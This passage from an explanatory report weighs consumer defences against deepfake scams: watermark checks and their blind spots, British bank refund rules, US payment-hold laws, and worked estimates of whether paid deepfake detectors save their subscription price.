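If the check finds a mark, an AI tool very probably processed the file. OpenAI cautions that the mark doesn't show how much the tool changed. A real photograph brightened with ChatGPT can carry the same watermark as one generated entirely by AI. Still, a mark on a supposedly genuine recording of a celebrity giving investment advice is a very good reason not to follow that advice.

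If the check finds nothing, the file could still be fake. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, saw Google's checker miss a Google-made image after someone photographed it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. OpenAI's page doesn't accept video. Scammers can also use software that adds no mark.

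In a hypothetical example, half of 100 suspicious files are fake, 30 percent of the fakes come from tools that mark their output, and 80 percent of those marks survive. Checking for marks exposes 12 of the 50 fakes. Of the 88 files without a mark, 38 are fake, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a file is fake only from 50 to 43 percent. No study appears to have measured whether such checks reduce losses.

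### Banks that slow a payment down

A bank can stop a scam payment without knowing whether a video was fake. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. No other country requires this, according to Seers of Reuters. The rule gave banks a strong reason to improve their warnings, hold risky payments, check that the payee's name matches the account, and call customers who seemed to be under a scammer's influence.

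Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, found that the value of scam transfers was about 21 percent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. The drop was £73 million a year, compared with £44–56 million a year in extra costs for banks and payment firms. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, there was no control group. The biggest falls came at firms that previously had the most fraud. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, but unusually bad results often improve without any intervention.

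The evidence is weakest for investment scams, the main concern with deepfake videos. The £73 million covers only scams that victims reported within six months, and many investment victims take longer to realize they were scammed. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, made this objection and noted that its own total for transfer scams rose 19 percent in 2025. Both figures can be right, because the trade body counts claims when banks close them and the evaluation counts scams when they occur. The refund rule also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

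British bank staff can also call the police when a customer at the counter seems to be a scam victim. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits these calls with preventing £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, two vulnerable customers who had already paid roofers £16,000 came to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van.

In the United States, about half the states let banks delay suspicious payments by older customers. The ABA Foundation's *State ‘Hold’ Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention* surveyed banks in 2024. Of the 42 that had used such a law, 43 percent said it had helped prevent exploitation, and a third said it was too early to tell. These are bankers' opinions, not based on measured losses. Forty-five percent reported negative reactions from customers, and 17 percent said customers had closed their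 accounts.

North Carolina's 2026 law lets banks hold some payments for 30 business days and extend the hold by another 30, according to WilmingtonBiz (2026). Nawrocki (2026) reports in *N.C. Banks Can Freeze Some Payments for 30 Days* that some people worry the law will delay legitimate payments. Customers can also name a trusted contact, a relative or friend whom the bank may call if a payment looks wrong. Nearly half of the banks that used hold laws had notified a trusted contact.

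The payment service Zelle (2026) says it sends millions of pre-payment warnings a year and requires refunds for certain impostor scams, even if the customer authorized the payment.

### What a detector saves in an average year

The FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses is about $3.30 a year for each of roughly 270 million American adults. A detector's yearly saving per adult is then

*saving* = $3.30 × *u* × *c* × *s* × *h*

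Here *u* adjusts the FBI's total to include AI scams it misses and exclude complaints that involved no deepfake. The factor *c* is the share of losses from fakes the product covers, *s* is the detector's sensitivity, and *h* is the share of warnings that users heed. The formula doesn't need a factor for scams that would have failed anyway, because the FBI counts money that people lost.

With *u* at 10, *c* at 0.3, *s* at 0.7 and *h* at 0.5, the saving is about $3.50 a year. All four values are assumptions, and the table varies them one at a time.

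| Factor | Low value | Saving | High value | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to the FBI's total (*u*) | 1 | $0.35 | 25 | $8.66 |
| Coverage (*c*) | 0.1 | $1.16 | 0.8 | $9.24 |
| Sensitivity (*s*) | 0.4 | $1.98 | 0.9 | $4.46 |
| Warnings heeded (*h*) | 0.2 | $1.39 | 0.9 | $6.24 |
| All four together | As above | $0.03 | As above | $53 |

Norton 360 Deluxe costs $49.99 for the first year and renews at $124.99. Even with all four factors at their high values, the value of the detector alone would just about cover the first-year price, but not the renewal price. A couple who share a plan can double every figure in the table, but the result is still below the renewal price.

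With the original values for coverage, sensitivity and warnings heeded, the renewal pays for itself only if the average adult loses $1,190 a year to deepfake scams. That would be about $320 billion nationally, 15 times the losses that Americans reported to the FBI for all internet crime in 2025. Even if the detector were perfect and covered everything, and users heeded every warning, the renewal would pay for itself only if national losses to deepfake scams were about $34 billion a year.

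The $3.50 from a deepfake detector alone looks generous in a rough comparison with the British evaluation. The £73 million in that evaluation came from controls on all kinds of transfer scam across the whole banking system, and it amounts to about £1.30, or less than $2, for each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults. However, the British figure leaves out unreported scams.

Reported losses from family-emergency calls were just over $5 million. By the same arithmetic, even if the true figure is ten times as high, a perfect passphrase would save the average adult only about 19 cents a year. A passphrase is still worth having, because it takes one conversation to set up and could save a particular family thousands of dollars.

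### The sellers' best reply

Hardly anyone pays $124.99 just for a detector. It is one feature of a suite, and adding it probably costs the seller very little per customer. Customers who would renew anyway for the other features get the detector free, so even an estimated saving of $3.50 a year is a gain. The full price matters when the detector is the reason a customer renews or chooses a paid suite over Defender. Bitdefender sells RealCheck separately for $59.88 a year, so it would need to save its users 17 times that estimate to cover its price.

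The losses are also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. The average AI-related investment complaint involved $145,100. If every loss were that size, the corrected average of $33 per adult would mean that one adult in 4,400 loses that much each year. People sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin.

Economists often model this with logarithms, which treat each halving of a person's savings as equally painful. If someone with savings *W* has a small chance *p* of losing an amount *x*, the most they should pay to remove the risk is roughly

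*p* × *W* × ln(*W* / (*W* − *x*))

For a person with $200,000, this gives $59 a year instead of $33. The detector removes only about a tenth of the risk, so its value rises from $3.50 to about $6. For someone with $160,000, who would lose nearly everything, it rises to about $9. Fear of ruin therefore makes the detector worth two or three times as much, but the renewal price is 36 times the original estimate of $3.50.

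Peace of mind is harder to price. Paying $10 a month is reasonable for a customer who worries less as a result, provided the detector works about as well as they believe. Some of that worry, however, comes from sellers advertising the threat.

### An older investor and a public figure

Age alone changes the result little. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million in AI-related losses to the FBI, or about $4.30 for each of the roughly 82 million Americans that age. With the same four factors, a detector would save each of them about $4.50 a year.

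The calculation is different for an older person who has savings and responds to investment pitches, because the average AI-related loss in this age group was about $112,000. For a loss of that size, the Norton renewal pays for itself if the person's own chance of losing the money to a deepfake scam is at least one in 94 a year. The average chance for the age group is about one in 2,600, even with the FBI's total multiplied by ten.

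Some people probably face a risk of one in 94. In the postal inspectors' trial, 28.6 percent of past victims who received no letter paid a scammer again within four months, though the trial concerned mail fraud. If the investor watches most pitches on a supported PC, coverage rises to 0.6 and a risk of one in 190 is enough to justify the subscription. But people at high risk may also be hard to persuade. If the investor heeds only one warning in five and coverage is 0.3, the risk has to be one in 38. Giving the bank the name of a trusted contact is free and can help whichever website the pitch appeared on.

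A public figure gets little extra from a detector, which looks for fakes in what the customer watches. A likeness service may be worth far more. Suppose that 100 fake advertisements a year use a television doctor's face, and that free tools deal with 40 of them. If a paid service finds half of the other 60 and gets 80 percent of those removed early enough to save $200 each in staff time and lost business, it is worth $4,800 a year to the doctor.

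For a private person with a 1-in-100 chance of appearing in a single such fake, the same service is worth 48 cents a year. These figures are invented too, and a sexual deepfake can do far more than $200 of harm. If early removal spared the victim harm they valued at $50,000, the service would be worth $120 a year.

### Time, data and false confidence

False alarms can use up most of the saving. In the earlier example of a person who watches 50 videos a day, the detector with 99.9 percent specificity gives about 18 false alarms a year. If each takes half a minute and an hour is worth $15, the lost time is worth $2.30, about two-thirds of the $3.50 saving. With the detector that has 96 percent specificity, the same person would lose six hours a year, worth about $91.

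Customers also give data to automatic scanners and likeness services. Some free tools collect less. Google says Scam Detection keeps no audio or transcript, and OpenAI says it stores files submitted for checking only if the law requires it. Using a passphrase doesn't require sharing data with any company.

False confidence could cost more than either. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too much on detectors, especially when the result matched their first impression. With the factors used above, the detector gives no warning for 79 percent of the losses, about $26 of the $33 per adult. If the lack of a warning made customers 13 percent more likely to fall for those scams, the extra losses would cancel the $3.50.
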